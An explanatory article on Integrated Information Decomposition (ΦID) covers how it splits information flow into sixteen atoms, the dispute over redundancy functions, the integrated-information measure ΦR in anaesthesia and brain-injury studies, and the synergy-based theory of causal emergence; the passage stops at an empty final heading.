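# Integrated Information Decomposition (ΦID): how it divides information flow, and what it says about integrated information and emergence

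## How ΦID divides the information a system carries forward

Integrated Information Decomposition (ΦID) is a mathematical framework that describes how a system of interacting parts carries information from one moment to the next. Researchers can apply it to any system whose parts they can record as parallel time series, such as two brain regions, a person's heartbeat and breathing, or the voices of a chorale. ΦID splits the total information that the system's present state gives about its next state according to whether, in each of the two states, that information is in one part alone, in each part separately, or only in the parts taken together.

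Mediano, Rosas and colleagues set out the first version of ΦID in *Beyond integrated information* in September 2019. Their 2021 paper, *Towards an extended taxonomy of information dynamics via Integrated Information Decomposition*, expanded it and applied it to physiological recordings and a simulated brain. They published the current version in PNAS on 22 September 2025, as *Toward a unified taxonomy of information dynamics via Integrated Information Decomposition*.

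### Mutual information and its parts

Information theory measures uncertainty in bits, and the outcome of a fair coin flip is worth one bit. The mutual information I(X;Y) between two variables is the average number of bits by which learning one of them reduces uncertainty about the other:

I(X;Y) = Σ p(x,y) log₂ [ p(x,y) / (p(x) p(y)) ]

Mutual information is zero when the variables are independent, and it is the same in both directions. For a system of two parts with present states X1 and X2 and next states Y1 and Y2, the time-delayed mutual information (TDMI) is I(X1,X2; Y1,Y2), the number of bits that the present state of the whole system provides about its next state. Because the TDMI is a single number, it can't be used to tell which part supplies the information.

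Paul Williams and Randall Beer proposed partial information decomposition (PID) in 2010 to answer that question for several sources and one target. Human vision gives a convenient picture. Both eyes cover the middle of a scene, so a person who closes one of them still sees it: this information is redundant. Each eye also covers a strip at the edge that the other misses, and this is unique information. Stereoscopic depth comes from comparing two slightly different images, so neither eye supplies it alone, and it is synergistic. For two sources and a target T, PID requires these quantities to add up as follows:

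- I(X1,X2; T) = Red + Un1 + Un2 + Syn
- I(X1; T) = Red + Un1
- I(X2; T) = Red + Un2

These three equations have four unknowns. Shannon's theory defines only the left-hand sides, so solving the equations requires an added formula for one of the unknowns, usually a redundancy function. Much of the later dispute stems from this missing formula.

PID also allows only one target, which is a problem when the target is the system's own future. Suppose X1 is a coin flip and X2 is noise. In one system the coin's value stays in part 1, and in another it moves to part 2. With the joint future as the target, PID gives one bit of unique information from part 1 in both cases, so it shows only where the information came from. Using the two future states as sources and the joint past as the target shows only where the information went. Doing both is still not enough, because the two decompositions give the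 row and column totals of a four-by-four table, and those totals don't determine the values in the cells.

### Sixteen atoms on a lattice

ΦID fills in that table. Each atom pairs one of the four PID types in the past with one of the four in the future, so that Red→Syn, for example, stands for information that either part carries now and that only the two parts together will carry next. Mediano and colleagues sort the sixteen atoms into six modes:

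| Past ↓ / Future → | Red | Un1 | Un2 | Syn |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Red | storage | erasure | erasure | upward causation |
| Un1 | copy | storage | transfer | upward causation |
| Un2 | copy | transfer | storage | upward causation |
| Syn | downward causation | downward causation | downward causation | storage |

In storage, information stays in the same part or combination of parts. Copying duplicates one part's information in another, erasure removes one of two duplicates, and transfer moves information from one part to another. In downward causation, a joint property of the parts affects their individual futures, and in upward causation, the individual parts affect a joint property. According to Mediano and colleagues, nobody had previously reported upward causation in this sense or the storage of synergy (Syn→Syn).

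To give the atoms values, ΦID first orders them. Among the four PID types, Red lies at the bottom, Un1 and Un2 lie side by side above it, and Syn lies at the top. This ordering is a lattice, meaning that any two elements have a lowest element at or above them both and a highest element at or below them both. The product of two copies of this lattice, one for the past and one for the future, has sixteen nodes. One node lies below a different node when it is at least as low in both the past and the future, so Red→Red is at the bottom and Syn→Syn is at the top.

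Each node has a double redundancy, which is the sum of its own atom and all the atoms beneath it. Two axioms constrain this quantity.

1. *Compatibility.* If one end of the node names a single source or target (one part, or the pair taken jointly), the double redundancy must equal an ordinary PID redundancy. If both ends do, it must equal a mutual information.
2. *Subset equality.* Adding a group of parts to an end that already lists a subset of that group changes nothing. Whatever part 1 supplies, parts 1 and 2 together supply as well.

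The second axiom is newer than the rest. In the 2019 and 2021 versions, it required that double redundancy never decrease moving up the lattice, a stronger condition than the current one that some commonly used redundancy functions do not meet.

Möbius inversion turns the cumulative quantities into atoms. In practice this means starting at the bottom and working upwards, at each node subtracting all the atoms that lie strictly below from the cumulative value. The node Un1→Un1 shows the principle. Its cumulative value is I(X1;Y1), the information that part 1 gives about its own future, which researchers call active information storage. Three nodes lie beneath it, so

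I(X1;Y1) = Red→Red + Red→Un1 + Un1→Red + Un1→Un1.

Solving for the sixteen atoms requires sixteen equations. Mediano and colleagues count nine from ordinary mutual informations, one for each pairing of a past group (part 1, part 2 or both) with a future group. Single-target redundancies supply six more, three forward and three backward. A value for the double-redundancy atom, Red→Red, supplies the last. Given a PID redundancy function, this one value fixes the other fifteen atoms, a result Mediano and colleagues call "15-for-free".

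Some findings follow from the decomposition itself, before anyone chooses a formula for calculating the atoms. Transfer entropy, I(X1;Y2|X2), is a standard measure of information flow from one part to another. It is the sum of Un1→Un2, Un1→Red, Syn→Un2 and Syn→Red. Only the first is transfer in the ordinary sense. The second, duplication, is also in the sum for active information storage above, so the two measures overlap by definition, although researchers treat them as independent. Mediano and colleagues tested whether this overlap matters in practice on 1,053 datasets of biological, physical, social and synthetic time series. The average correlation between storage and transfer was 0.17, and it fell to −0.001 when they controlled for duplication.

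### Three systems of two bits

Three small systems show what the atoms distinguish. In each, the present states X1 and X2 are independent fair coin flips and the TDMI is one bit.

In the *copy transfer* system, part 2 copies the value of part 1 (Y2 = X1), while Y1 is a fresh coin flip. I(X1;Y2) is one bit. Every node below Un1→Un2 is zero, because X2 carries no information about Y2, and X1 carries none about Y1. The whole bit therefore belongs to Un1→Un2.

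In the *downward XOR*, Y1 is 0 if X1 and X2 agree and 1 if they differ, and Y2 is an independent coin flip. Neither X1 nor X2 alone gives any information about Y1, but together they determine it. ΦID labels this bit Syn→Un1 because it starts as synergy and ends in part 1 alone.

The *parity-preserving random* system preserves only whether its two values agree. If X1 and X2 agree, the next state is 00 or 11 with equal chance, and otherwise it is 01 or 10 with equal chance. The mutual information between current and next states is zero whenever either side is a single part. The one bit carried forward is therefore Syn→Syn, because only the two parts together predict anything, and they predict only their joint next state. Storage in each part and transfer entropy between them are also zero, so an analyst who relied on those two measures would conclude that the system has no dynamics.

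Mediano and colleagues prove that these values hold for any double-redundancy function that is non-negative, follows the order of the lattice, and never exceeds the information supplied by the weaker of two sources.

### Choosing a redundancy function

Less tidy systems do depend on the formula. Most applications use minimum mutual information (MMI), which Adam Barrett proposed for PID in 2015. It sets the redundancy of several sources equal to the smallest amount of information that any one of them gives about the target. The extension to ΦID follows the same pattern:

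Red→Red = the minimum over i and j of I(Xi;Yj).

An easy test is a pair of independent fair bits that each keep their value, so that Y1 = X1 and Y2 = X2. The TDMI is two bits, and intuition suggests one bit of storage in each part and nothing else. Calculating the atoms from the MMI formulas gives something different:

| Past ↓ / Future → | Red | Un1 | Un2 | Syn |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Red | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
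| Un1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | −1 |
| Un2 | 0 | 0 | 1 | −1 |
| Syn | 1 | −1 | −1 | 2 |

The entries add up to two bits, as they must, but four atoms are negative, and the calculation assigns two bits of persistent synergy (Syn→Syn) to two independent coins. More generally, if two independent parts carry a and b bits of information about their own futures, Syn→Syn equals twice the smaller of the two numbers, whatever the distributions. A positive Syn→Syn under MMI therefore doesn't prove that the parts interact.

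The problem originates in ordinary PID. X1 and X2 each give one bit about the joint future, so MMI, which takes the minimum, records one bit of redundancy even though each source supplies a different half of the future state. *Novel Inconsistency Results for Partial Information Decomposition* (Matthias, Makkeh and colleagues, 2025) recounts Harder and colleagues' objection that Williams and Beer's original function treats equal amounts of information as the same information. The debate produced a remedy, the independent identity property, which requires two independent sources to have zero redundancy about a target that simply lists them both.

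Robin Ince's common change in surprisal (CCS) meets that requirement. It computes the overlap in information for each combination of values, and counts the overlap only where the sources shift the probability of the outcome in the same direction. The ΦID extension applies the same rule to two sources and two targets. For the two persistent bits, CCS gives Un1→Un1 = Un2→Un2 = 1 and zero for every other atom, which is the intuitive answer. However, it too can produce negative atoms, and it does not always respect the order of the lattice. Thomas Varley has built another version of ΦID on shared exclusions, a redundancy function based on the possibilities that the sources jointly rule out. For the two-bit copy, Matthias and colleagues put that function's redundancy at log₂(4/3), or about 0.415 bits, which is between the values the other functions give.

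Two sets of results from 2025 limit how far a better function could avoid these oddities. Matthias and colleagues prove that no PID can combine three properties of ordinary mutual information, although any two are compatible. The properties are that its parts are never negative, that it obeys a chain rule (information about a pair equals information about the first member plus information about the second given the first), and that it does not change when one relabels the outcomes. Their counterexample needs only two independent bits, S1 and S2, as sources, with the pair of S1 and the XOR of the two bits as the target. Applying the chain rule starting with S1 gives zero redundancy, because S2 gives no information about S1, and S1 adds nothing once it is known. Starting with the XOR instead gives one bit of redundancy, because neither source alone gives information about the XOR, but once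 the XOR is known, each source determines S1. The redundancy therefore depends on the order in which one writes the target.

Lyu, Clark and Raviv (2025) reach a more encouraging result for two sources. In *Multivariate Partial Information Decomposition*, they give an explicit formula that meets every axiom on their list, including independent identity. This doesn't contradict the less encouraging result, because their list omits the chain rule. For three or more sources, they argue that decompositions on the redundancy lattice become internally inconsistent, and they recommend abandoning the lattice. If they are right, ΦID is better founded for pairs than for larger groups.

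Mediano and colleagues accept that the desired properties conflict and that no function is best for every purpose. They compare choosing a function to choosing a prior in Bayesian statistics, the probabilities an analyst assumes before seeing the data. No prior suits every problem, so good practice is to check whether the conclusions hold under a different one. They followed this practice, using CCS as the main function and MMI as the check in 2021, and the reverse in 2025. They also point out that many PID formulas coincide with MMI for Gaussian variables. This defence is weaker than it sounds, because that result, which is Barrett's, concerns a one-dimensional target, and the problem with the persistent bits arises when the target is the joint future.

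Their main evidence for robustness is a rank correlation of 0.95, over the 1,053 datasets, between MMI and CCS values of ΦR, a corrected measure of integrated information. This is good evidence that ΦR is robust but poor evidence that each atom is, because ΦR consists of mutual informations, which are the same under every redundancy function, plus the single atom Red→Red. For the persistent bits, both functions give a ΦR of zero, but Syn→Syn is 2 under one and 0 under the other. The analogy with priors is reasonable, but it means researchers must repeat the check for whichever atom their conclusion depends on.

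### Size, time and estimation

The number of atoms grows very fast with the number of parts. Two parts have four PID types, three have 18 and four have 166, and ΦID squares these numbers, giving 16, 324 and 27,556 atoms. In *The Fast Möbius Transform*, Jansma, Mediano and Rosas (2024) report that full calculations had previously been possible only for two parts. They found a direct formula for the coefficients of the Möbius inversion, which made the calculation possible for four. They used it to compare chord changes in Bach's chorales and Corelli's string music, and found more upward and downward causation in Bach's. With four parts, some categories overlap. For example, when soprano, alto and tenor together predict the next note of the bass, that counts as both downward causation and transfer. Most studies still analyse larger systems pair by pair.

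ΦID also covers only two moments. That is enough if the system is Markovian, meaning that its next state depends only on its present state. The analysis may miss information carried by a system that has a longer memory or important unrecorded variables. All atoms are calculated from the joint probabilities of present and next states. If these probabilities come from passive observation, the atoms describe prediction, even though some modes have "causation" in their names. Mediano and colleagues allow a causal reading when the probabilities reflect interventions on the system and certain other conditions hold.

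Estimating those probabilities is a separate problem. Until 2026, researchers could compute ΦID only for discrete data or by assuming that continuous data was Gaussian. *DIPHINE* (Galeano Muñoz, Bounoua and colleagues, 2026) removed that restriction with a neural estimator. It trains one diffusion model, the type of network behind many image generators, to estimate all nine mutual informations, then applies MMI and Möbius inversion as before. The paper also proves how errors in these estimates affect the atoms. The error in Red→Red comes from one estimate, while the error in Syn→Syn combines errors from four or six, at least as many as for any other atom. In simulated systems with known answers and 100,000 time points, the average error was about 0.001 nats for Red→Red and between 0.018 and 0.036 nats for Syn→Syn (one nat is about 1.44 bits). The method handled parts with up to ten dimensions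 each. At ten dimensions it clearly beat the alternatives, but at three or five an older estimator did about as well. It still covers only two parts, and because it relies on MMI, it can still produce negative atoms.

Both groups analysed the same public recordings of heartbeat and breathing in healthy people watching the film *Fantasia*. Mediano and colleagues assumed Gaussian data and attributed the stronger flow from breath to heart mainly to Syn→Un, in which a joint property of the two signals shows up only in the heart's next state. Galeano Muñoz and colleagues did not make that assumption and found that Syn→Red was the largest component of transfer entropy in both directions. The teams prepared the data separately, so the Gaussian assumption may not explain the whole difference. Both found that the transfer entropy in these recordings was mostly synergy.

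## What ΦID shows about integrated information, in theory and in brains

Integrated information theory (IIT), which the neuroscientist Giulio Tononi introduced in 2004, holds that consciousness is integrated information, meaning the information that a system generates as a whole beyond what its parts generate separately. *A synergistic workspace for human consciousness revealed by Integrated Information Decomposition* (Luppi, Mediano and colleagues, 2024) summarises the theory as implying that any system that integrates information is conscious, whatever its organisation.

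To test this idea on a brain, researchers need a number for integration, and they have proposed several. David Balduzzi and Tononi put forward an early one in 2008, and Adam Barrett and Anil Seth adapted it to recorded data in 2011. It is now known as whole-minus-sum Φ (ΦWMS). For two parts,

ΦWMS = I(X1,X2; Y1,Y2) − I(X1;Y1) − I(X2;Y2).

This is the TDMI minus each part's active information storage. For larger systems, researchers must first divide the parts into groups, and they usually look for the division with the weakest link between the groups.

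The copy transfer, downward XOR and parity-preserving systems each carry one bit forward, and no part of any of them predicts its own future. ΦWMS is therefore 1 − 0 − 0 = 1 for all three. The bit is transfer in the first system, downward causation in the second and persistent synergy in the third. ΦWMS gives the correct amount of integration but doesn't distinguish a part that copies its neighbour from a pair that preserves only a joint property.

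### What the different measures respond to

Mediano and colleagues compared ΦWMS with three other measures.

- ΦG, or geometric integrated information, is the distance between the system's actual probabilities and the closest set of probabilities in which each part's future depends only on its own past.
- ψ is the synergy that the two parts have about their joint future. (The capital letter Ψ stands for a different quantity, a test for emergence.)
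- Causal density is the average of the transfer entropies in the two directions.

To find out which atoms each measure responds to, Mediano and colleagues designed sixteen systems that each have one bit in a single atom and nothing anywhere else. The recipe starts with a hidden coin flip. To make the bit redundant, one copies it into both parts. To make it unique, one puts it in one part and fills the other with noise. To make it synergistic, one picks two random values that agree or differ according to the coin. Doing this once for the present and once for the future produces any of the sixteen atoms. The sign of each measure in these systems is as follows, with mirror-image atoms sharing a row:

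| Only atom present | ΦWMS | ΦG | ψ | Causal density |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Red→Red | − | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Red→Un | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Red→Syn | + | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Un→Red | 0 | + | 0 | + |
| Un→Un, same part | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Un→Un, other part | + | + | 0 | + |
| Un→Syn | + | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Syn→Red | + | + | + | + |
| Syn→Un | + | + | + | + |
| Syn→Syn | + | 0 | + | 0 |

Downward causation (Syn→Red and Syn→Un) is the only case in which all four measures are positive. The parity-preserving system, whose one bit is Syn→Syn, is integrated according to ΦWMS and ψ but not according to ΦG and causal density. Mediano and colleagues conclude that the measures are not rival approximations of one concept, and that no single number can describe a system's dynamics. The table supports them, although ΦG and causal density differ in size but have the same sign in every row, so the four measures show only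 three patterns of sign.

Causal density also counts Syn→Red twice, because it adds the transfer entropies in both directions and each includes Syn→Red. In an example from Mediano and colleagues, both future bits equal the XOR of the two present bits. The transfer entropies add up to two bits, although the whole system carries only one bit forward, and subtracting Syn→Red once corrects the total. Transfer entropy similarly overlaps with active information storage, because both include duplication (Un1→Red). Controlling for duplication lowered the correlation between the two measures in 83% of the 1,053 datasets, in one dataset from 0.50 to −0.02. Many datasets still had clear positive or negative correlations afterwards, so storage and transfer can be related for other reasons. Mediano and colleagues obtained a consistent result with CCS.

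### Negative integration and its correction

ΦWMS can fall below zero because of the minus sign in the table's top row. This is a long-standing objection to the measure, since it is hard to say what a negatively integrated system or, if IIT were right, negative consciousness would be.

Writing ΦWMS in atoms shows where the negative values come from. The TDMI contains all sixteen atoms once. Each part's active information storage contains four of them. Red→Red is in both sets, so ΦWMS subtracts it twice after counting it once:

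ΦWMS = (the seven atoms with Syn at either end) + Un1→Un2 + Un2→Un1 − Red→Red.

This step needs no redundancy function. Whenever Red→Red exceeds the other nine atoms combined, ΦWMS is negative. The simplest case is one persistent bit that both parts hold, so X1, X2, Y1 and Y2 are all equal. The TDMI is one bit, but each part predicts one bit of its own future, so ΦWMS = 1 − 1 − 1 = −1.

Mediano and colleagues' remedy is to add Red→Red back, which gives revised Φ (ΦR). Under MMI the formula is

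ΦR = I(X1,X2; Y1,Y2) − I(X1;Y1) − I(X2;Y2) + the minimum over i and j of I(Xi;Yj).

For the duplicated bit, ΦR is −1 + 1 = 0, which is reasonable for two copies of the same thing. Under MMI, ΦR cannot be negative. By the chain rule, the TDMI is at least I(X1;Y1) + I(X2;Y2) minus either of the cross terms, I(X1;Y2) or I(X2;Y1). It is also at least as large as I(X1;Y1) or I(X2;Y2) alone. Adding back the smallest of these four terms therefore makes ΦR zero or greater.

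In a continuous example, the two measures diverge gradually. In Mediano and colleagues' autoregressive pair, each part's next value is 0.4 times the sum of both present values, plus random noise that may be correlated between the parts. The present values affect the next ones only through their sum, which retains 0.8 of its value at each step, so the TDMI is 0.737 bits however correlated the noise is.

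| Correlation of the noise | TDMI (bits) | ΦWMS (bits) | ΦR (bits) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.737 | 0.124 | 0.431 |
| 0.9 | 0.737 | −0.645 | 0.046 |

With independent noise, each part is a separate, imperfect reading of the sum, and having both helps predict the future. With highly correlated noise, the readings are almost the same. ΦR then approaches zero, while ΦWMS becomes strongly negative.

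The choice of measure can reverse a conclusion about the brain. Mediano and colleagues simulated 83 brain regions with realistic anatomical connections and gradually strengthened the coupling between them. At a coupling of about 2, firing rates rose sharply. Around that point ΦWMS, averaged over pairs of regions, fell below zero, while ΦR peaked. The team counts this in ΦR's favour, because the same coupling best fits data from awake people and, according to earlier work, wakefulness needs high integration. But this link between wakefulness and integration is part of what brain studies of consciousness are meant to test, and the argument assumes it.

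ΦR also misses some interactions, because it leaves out copying (Un→Red). If part 1 writes its value into both parts, ΦR is zero, even though part 1 completely determines part 2.

Under MMI, ΦR can also be positive when the parts don't affect each other. Suppose two such parts each retain 0.8 of their own value at every step, and the noise reaching them has a correlation of 0.9. The TDMI is 1.474 bits and each part predicts 0.737 bits of its own future, so ΦWMS is zero, as are ΦG and causal density. But because the shared noise makes the parts similar, each also predicts 0.527 bits of the other's future. MMI counts this as Red→Red, and adding it back to ΦWMS gives a ΦR of 0.527 bits. This matters for brain recordings, where many signals change slowly and share sources of noise.

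### The synergistic workspace

Most brain studies that use ΦID rely on functional MRI (fMRI), which tracks blood oxygen as an indirect sign of neural activity. Researchers divide the brain into regions, average the signal within each one and apply ΦID to every pair of regions.

Luppi and colleagues used this method in 2024 to connect IIT with global neuronal workspace theory. In that theory, consciousness requires both integrating information and broadcasting it from a central workspace to the rest of the brain. They analysed resting scans of 100 people from the Human Connectome Project, a public collection of brain data, dividing each brain into 454 regions. They ranked the regions by total synergy with all other regions and by total redundancy, then subtracted one rank from the other. They call the regions that ranked high on synergy relative to redundancy the synergistic workspace.

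They then divided the workspace according to how widely each region's connections spread over eight known brain networks. For this they used the participation coefficient,

P = 1 − Σ (k_s / k)²,

where k is the total strength of a region's connections and k_s is the strength of those that go to network s. P is zero if all the connections go to one network and rises as they spread out. Workspace regions that ranked higher on P for synergy than for redundancy became "gateways", which in the proposed design collect information, and the rest became "broadcasters", which distribute it. The gateways were mostly in the default mode network, a set of regions involved in memory and thinking about oneself. The broadcasters were mainly in the executive control network, especially the lateral prefrontal cortex, where workspace theorists already expected to find them.

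That last match is encouraging, but the map is less secure than ΦR. MMI assigns synergy even to independent parts that predict their own futures, so a region may rank high partly because its activity changes slowly. The paper also describes its synergy measure as persistent synergy (Syn→Syn), but the formula in its Methods is for ψ, the sum of all four atoms that start as synergy. Neither synergy nor redundancy between a pair of regions has a direction, so "gateway" and "broadcaster" are interpretations of the network's shape, not descriptions of an observed flow.

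### Integrated information when consciousness is lost

The same study measured ΦR in 15 volunteers before, during and after anaesthesia with propofol, and in 22 patients with chronic disorders of consciousness after brain injury. Luppi and colleagues looked for connections that changed in the same direction in three comparisons: patients against awake volunteers, propofol against wakefulness, and propofol against recovery. Requiring all three rules out changes that are only a side effect of propofol or only a consequence of injury.

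In all three comparisons, ΦR fell between gateway regions of the default mode network. It also rose between some regions, notably in the lateral prefrontal cortex. The increases varied with the brain atlas and statistical threshold, but the main decreases did not. The only changes in ΦWMS shared across the comparisons were increases, which is the opposite of what IIT predicts.

A larger study followed in January 2026. Luppi, Uhrig and colleagues (2026), in *Convergent transcriptomic and connectomic controllers of information integration and its anaesthetic breakdown*, compared average ΦR over all pairs of regions in four species:

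| Species | Awake scans | Scans under anaesthesia | Average ΦR under anaesthesia |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human | 15 people | The same 15, sevoflurane | Fell, then rose on recovery |
| Macaque | 24 runs | Sevoflurane (11 runs), propofol (23), ketamine (22) | Fell with all three |
| Marmoset | 48 runs | Sevoflurane, propofol, isoflurane (48 runs each) | Fell with all three |
| Mouse | 10 mice | Halothane (19 mice), medetomidine–isoflurane (14) | Fell with halothane only |

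The macaque runs came from no more than three animals per condition and the marmoset runs from four, so there were far fewer independent subjects than scans. The exception in mice may be due to analysing regions in pairs. Luppi and colleagues also drew 2,000 random sets of six regions, split each into two groups of three and measured ΦR between the groups. Measured this way, ΦR fell significantly under both anaesthetics used in mice.

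The study's most informative experiment separates the drug from its effect on behaviour. Two macaques received deep brain stimulation while still being given propofol. Stimulating the central thalamus roused them and raised ΦR, and both effects were larger at the higher voltage. Stimulating a control site, the ventrolateral thalamus, did not rouse the one animal tested there. In that animal, ΦR rose slightly at the lower voltage but didn't change significantly at the higher one. ΦR therefore followed arousal more closely than it followed the presence of the drug, though not perfectly.

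The team compared ΦR with three other measures by using all four to predict the macaques' scores on an arousal scale from 0 to 11. Together the measures explained 57% of the variation, and ΦR accounted for 51% of the explained variation, or about 29% of the total. When the team added ordinary correlation between regions to the model, ΦR still accounted for 46% of the explained variation, compared with 15% for correlation. The older measures performed poorly in the wider data. Under anaesthesia, ΦWMS did not change in humans or macaques, and it rose in marmosets and mice. Causal density fell in anaesthetised humans but did not recover when they woke.

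The two studies agree less about where integration fails. In the 2024 study, the losses shared by anaesthesia and brain injury were in the default mode network. In the 2026 study, the most widespread losses were in visual, sensory and movement areas, although association areas, including parts of the default mode network, also lost integration. Luppi and colleagues see no contradiction, and the 2024 study did keep only the shared changes. Still, the 2026 pattern makes it harder to argue that unconsciousness is specifically a failure of the gateways.

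The 2026 study also suggests a mechanism. Of 81 genes, *PVALB*, a marker of certain inhibitory neurons, had activity that most consistently matched the regional losses. In computer models of human, macaque and mouse brains, strengthening inhibition in proportion to *PVALB* activity lowered ΦR more than strengthening it according to randomised maps.

### From ΦR to consciousness

These results make ΦR a promising marker of anaesthesia, but inferring anything about consciousness from them takes further steps. The animal experiments measured responsiveness, and a subject can be conscious without responding. Luppi and colleagues cite reports of dreaming in up to 27% of anaesthesia cases and accept that some of their volunteers may have been conscious but disconnected from their surroundings. Their criteria for the patient group also allowed people in a minimally conscious state, who show some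 signs of awareness.

The measurements are also coarse. Luppi and colleagues acknowledge that an average over pairs of regions is not the integrated information of a whole brain. The sets of six only partly solve this problem. Their human scans took one image every two seconds, which is much slower than neurons exchange signals.

Anaesthesia could change ΦR through shared noise in the fMRI signals. Anaesthetics alter breathing, heart rate and blood vessels, and anaesthetised subjects move less. Any of these could change how similar two signals are, and the example of the two unconnected parts shows that ΦR can change with that similarity alone. Luppi and colleagues repeated their 2026 analysis after subtracting the ΦR of scrambled data and got essentially the same results. This rules out one kind of estimation error but not shared noise. Shared noise raises ΦR through the link between past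 and future, which scrambling destroys, so the subtraction doesn't remove its effect.

Their three re-tests for head motion examined a different measure, transition energy, which estimates how much input a brain would need to move from one activity pattern to the next. For ΦR, they show only that its correlation with transition energy remains after correcting for motion in the primate data. Motion is a smaller concern in macaques and mice because every scan was already below a strict motion limit. The thalamic stimulation also helps, since propofol was present throughout.

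The largest gap is between ΦR and IIT. ΦR is based on the 2008 version of the theory. Later versions (IIT 3.0 and 4.0) define integrated information by a system's causal structure, meaning how its parts would affect one another if someone set them to various states. But the brain studies calculate ΦR from observed activity.

ΦR can differ even when the causal connections are identical, as in a system of two bits that swap values at every step. If both start at 0, they remain at 0, so a recording contains no variation and ΦR is zero. If an experimenter sets them to all four combinations equally often, the TDMI is two bits, neither bit's value predicts its own next value, and ΦR is two bits.

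Mediano and colleagues note that ΦID can also analyse the second kind of data. Doing this for a brain would require knowing how it responds to every possible state, and the result would still not be the Φ of current IIT, which uses a different formula. Luppi and colleagues chose the older version because IIT 3.0 is impossible to compute for more than a few logic gates. They present ΦR as an indicator that tracks consciousness, without claiming that it causes consciousness or is identical to it. A fall in ΦR under anaesthesia is therefore what IIT would lead us to expect, but it is only weak evidence for IIT over other theories that also give integration a role.

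ΦID also raises the question of whether consciousness should have a single measure. In *What it is like to be a bit* (2021), Luppi, Mediano and colleagues argued that researchers should decompose integrated information as well as measure its amount. Two organisms could have the same ΦR arising from different atoms, as the three two-bit systems do, and the paper proposes that such differences correspond to different modes of consciousness. It also introduces a second quantity, the "ΦR-ing ratio", for how efficiently a system uses information in conscious processing.

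The paper outlines how researchers might match atoms to features of experience, starting with the sense of self, but it does not establish such a match. A match would depend more on the choice of redundancy function than the anaesthesia results do, because functions that give similar results for ΦR can still give different results for its atoms.

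## How ΦID is used to define and measure emergence

The atoms that begin as synergy also underlie a theory of emergence. Philosophers call a property emergent when it belongs to a whole and seems to have effects that the parts don't account for. The philosopher Mark Bedau called the strong version of this idea "uncomfortably like magic". It makes two claims that look incompatible: that the property supervenes on the parts, meaning their state fixes it completely, and that it has causal power the parts lack.

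In *Reconciling emergences*, Rosas, Mediano and colleagues (2020) avoid the conflict by applying the two claims to different times. The parts determine the property at a given moment, and the property's causal power consists in what it predicts about the next moment.

### Emergence as synergy

In their theory, a feature V is any quantity computed from the system's present state, with or without added noise. It is supervenient if it adds nothing to a prediction of the future for someone who already knows the whole present state. A supervenient feature is causally emergent if

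Un(V; Y1,Y2 | X1,X2) > 0,

which means that V gives information about the next state that neither part gives alone. The comparison has to be with single parts, because no supervenient feature can add anything to all of them together. A stricter version, emergence of order k, compares V with every group of up to k parts.

The central theorem is that a system has a causally emergent feature if and only if its parts have synergy about its next state. The proof treats the entire present state as a feature. The synergy is what this feature predicts beyond the single parts. Every other feature is computed from the present state, so none can predict more beyond the parts. Rosas and colleagues therefore call the synergy a system's emergence capacity. A researcher can measure it without guessing which feature is emergent. However, the feature used in the proof is a complete description of the system,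 so it is useless as a summary.

ΦID divides this capacity into two kinds of emergence:

Syn = (Syn→Un1 + Syn→Un2 + Syn→Red) + Syn→Syn.

The atoms in brackets are downward causation, as in the downward XOR. Syn→Syn is causal decoupling, in which a joint property predicts only another joint property, as in the system that preserves parity (whether the two bits agree). Rosas and colleagues compare a purely decoupled feature to a "statistical ghost" that persists without any single part influencing it. In 2025, Mediano and colleagues classified the same atom as storage, the category that also includes a part keeping its value.

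### Tests for large systems

Calculating synergy among many parts takes a redundancy function and a great deal of data. Rosas and colleagues therefore derived three tests from ordinary mutual information. With V′ as the feature's next value, they are:

- Ψ = I(V;V′) − Σᵢ I(Xi;V′)
- Δ = the maximum over j of [ I(V;Yj) − Σᵢ I(Xi;Yj) ]
- Γ = the maximum over j of I(V;Yj)

A positive Ψ is sufficient for causal emergence, and a positive Δ is sufficient for downward causation. A positive Ψ together with a Γ of zero is sufficient for causal decoupling. If V is the parity of two bits, the parity-preserving system has Ψ = 1 and Γ = 0. The downward XOR has Ψ = 0, because a new coin flip randomizes the next parity, but it has Δ = 1.

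V cannot predict V′ better than the whole present state does, so Ψ is at most I(X1,X2;V′) minus the information that X1 and X2 each provide about V′ on their own. That difference is at most the synergy about V′. Since V′ is computed from the next state, the synergy about V′ is at most the synergy about the next state. If Ψ is positive, the synergy about the next state must therefore be positive too, which proves that the system has some emergent feature, though not necessarily V.

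A negative Ψ is inconclusive, because the sum over parts counts shared information more than once. Suppose three parts each hold a copy of the same persistent bit, plus a second bit of their own. As before, the second bits change at random but preserve their parity. Let V consist of the shared bit and the parity. V predicts two bits of its own future and each part predicts one bit of it, so Ψ = 2 − 3 = −1, even though the parity is just as emergent as it would be without the shared bit.

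### Gliders, flocks and monkeys

Rosas and colleagues first tried the tests on Conway's Game of Life, a grid of cells that switch on and off according to their neighbours. Some patterns, such as gliders, travel across the grid and behave like particles. The team ran 50,000 simulations of particle collisions on a 15-by-15 grid, each lasting 1,000 steps. The feature V recorded which types of particle were present, regardless of position. V shared 0.99 bits of information with its own final value, and Ψ was 0.58. Γ was 0.009, close to the zero that causal decoupling requires, so the team suggests the particles may be decoupled from the cells.

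This agrees with intuition, but comparing V with single cells is a weak test. A particle covers several cells and its position varied between runs, so one cell could carry little information about the particle's type. Comparing V with pairs of cells would be a stricter test, but Ψ would then subtract 25,200 overlapping terms and could easily turn negative for that reason alone.

Their flocking study used ten simulated birds, or "boids", that steer towards the flock's centre, align with their neighbours and avoid the nearest one. The feature was the flock's centre of mass. Ψ was positive only when avoidance was moderate. With strong avoidance, no lasting flock formed and the centre became hard to predict. With no avoidance, the boids circled rigidly and the centre was easy to predict, but the boids shared so much information that the sum of what each one's state revealed about the centre's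 future exceeded what the centre's current position revealed.

To reduce this overlap, the team replaced each boid's position with its distance from the middle of the space and analysed changes in that distance. But a list of distances doesn't determine where the centre of mass is, so the feature is no longer strictly supervenient on the parts as measured. Rosas and colleagues warn that features which aren't supervenient can pass the test trivially.

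They also analysed recordings from 64 electrodes on the left hemisphere of macaques reaching for objects. Wrist position is not supervenient on the electrode signals, so they trained a decoder to predict it from them and used the decoder's output as V. At a delay of 8 milliseconds, Ψ was 1.275 and Γ was 0.049. Ψ stayed positive for delays of up to about 0.2 seconds. Rosas and colleagues conclude that information about movement emerges from the cortex's collective activity, and call the analysis a proof of concept.

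### Correcting for shared information

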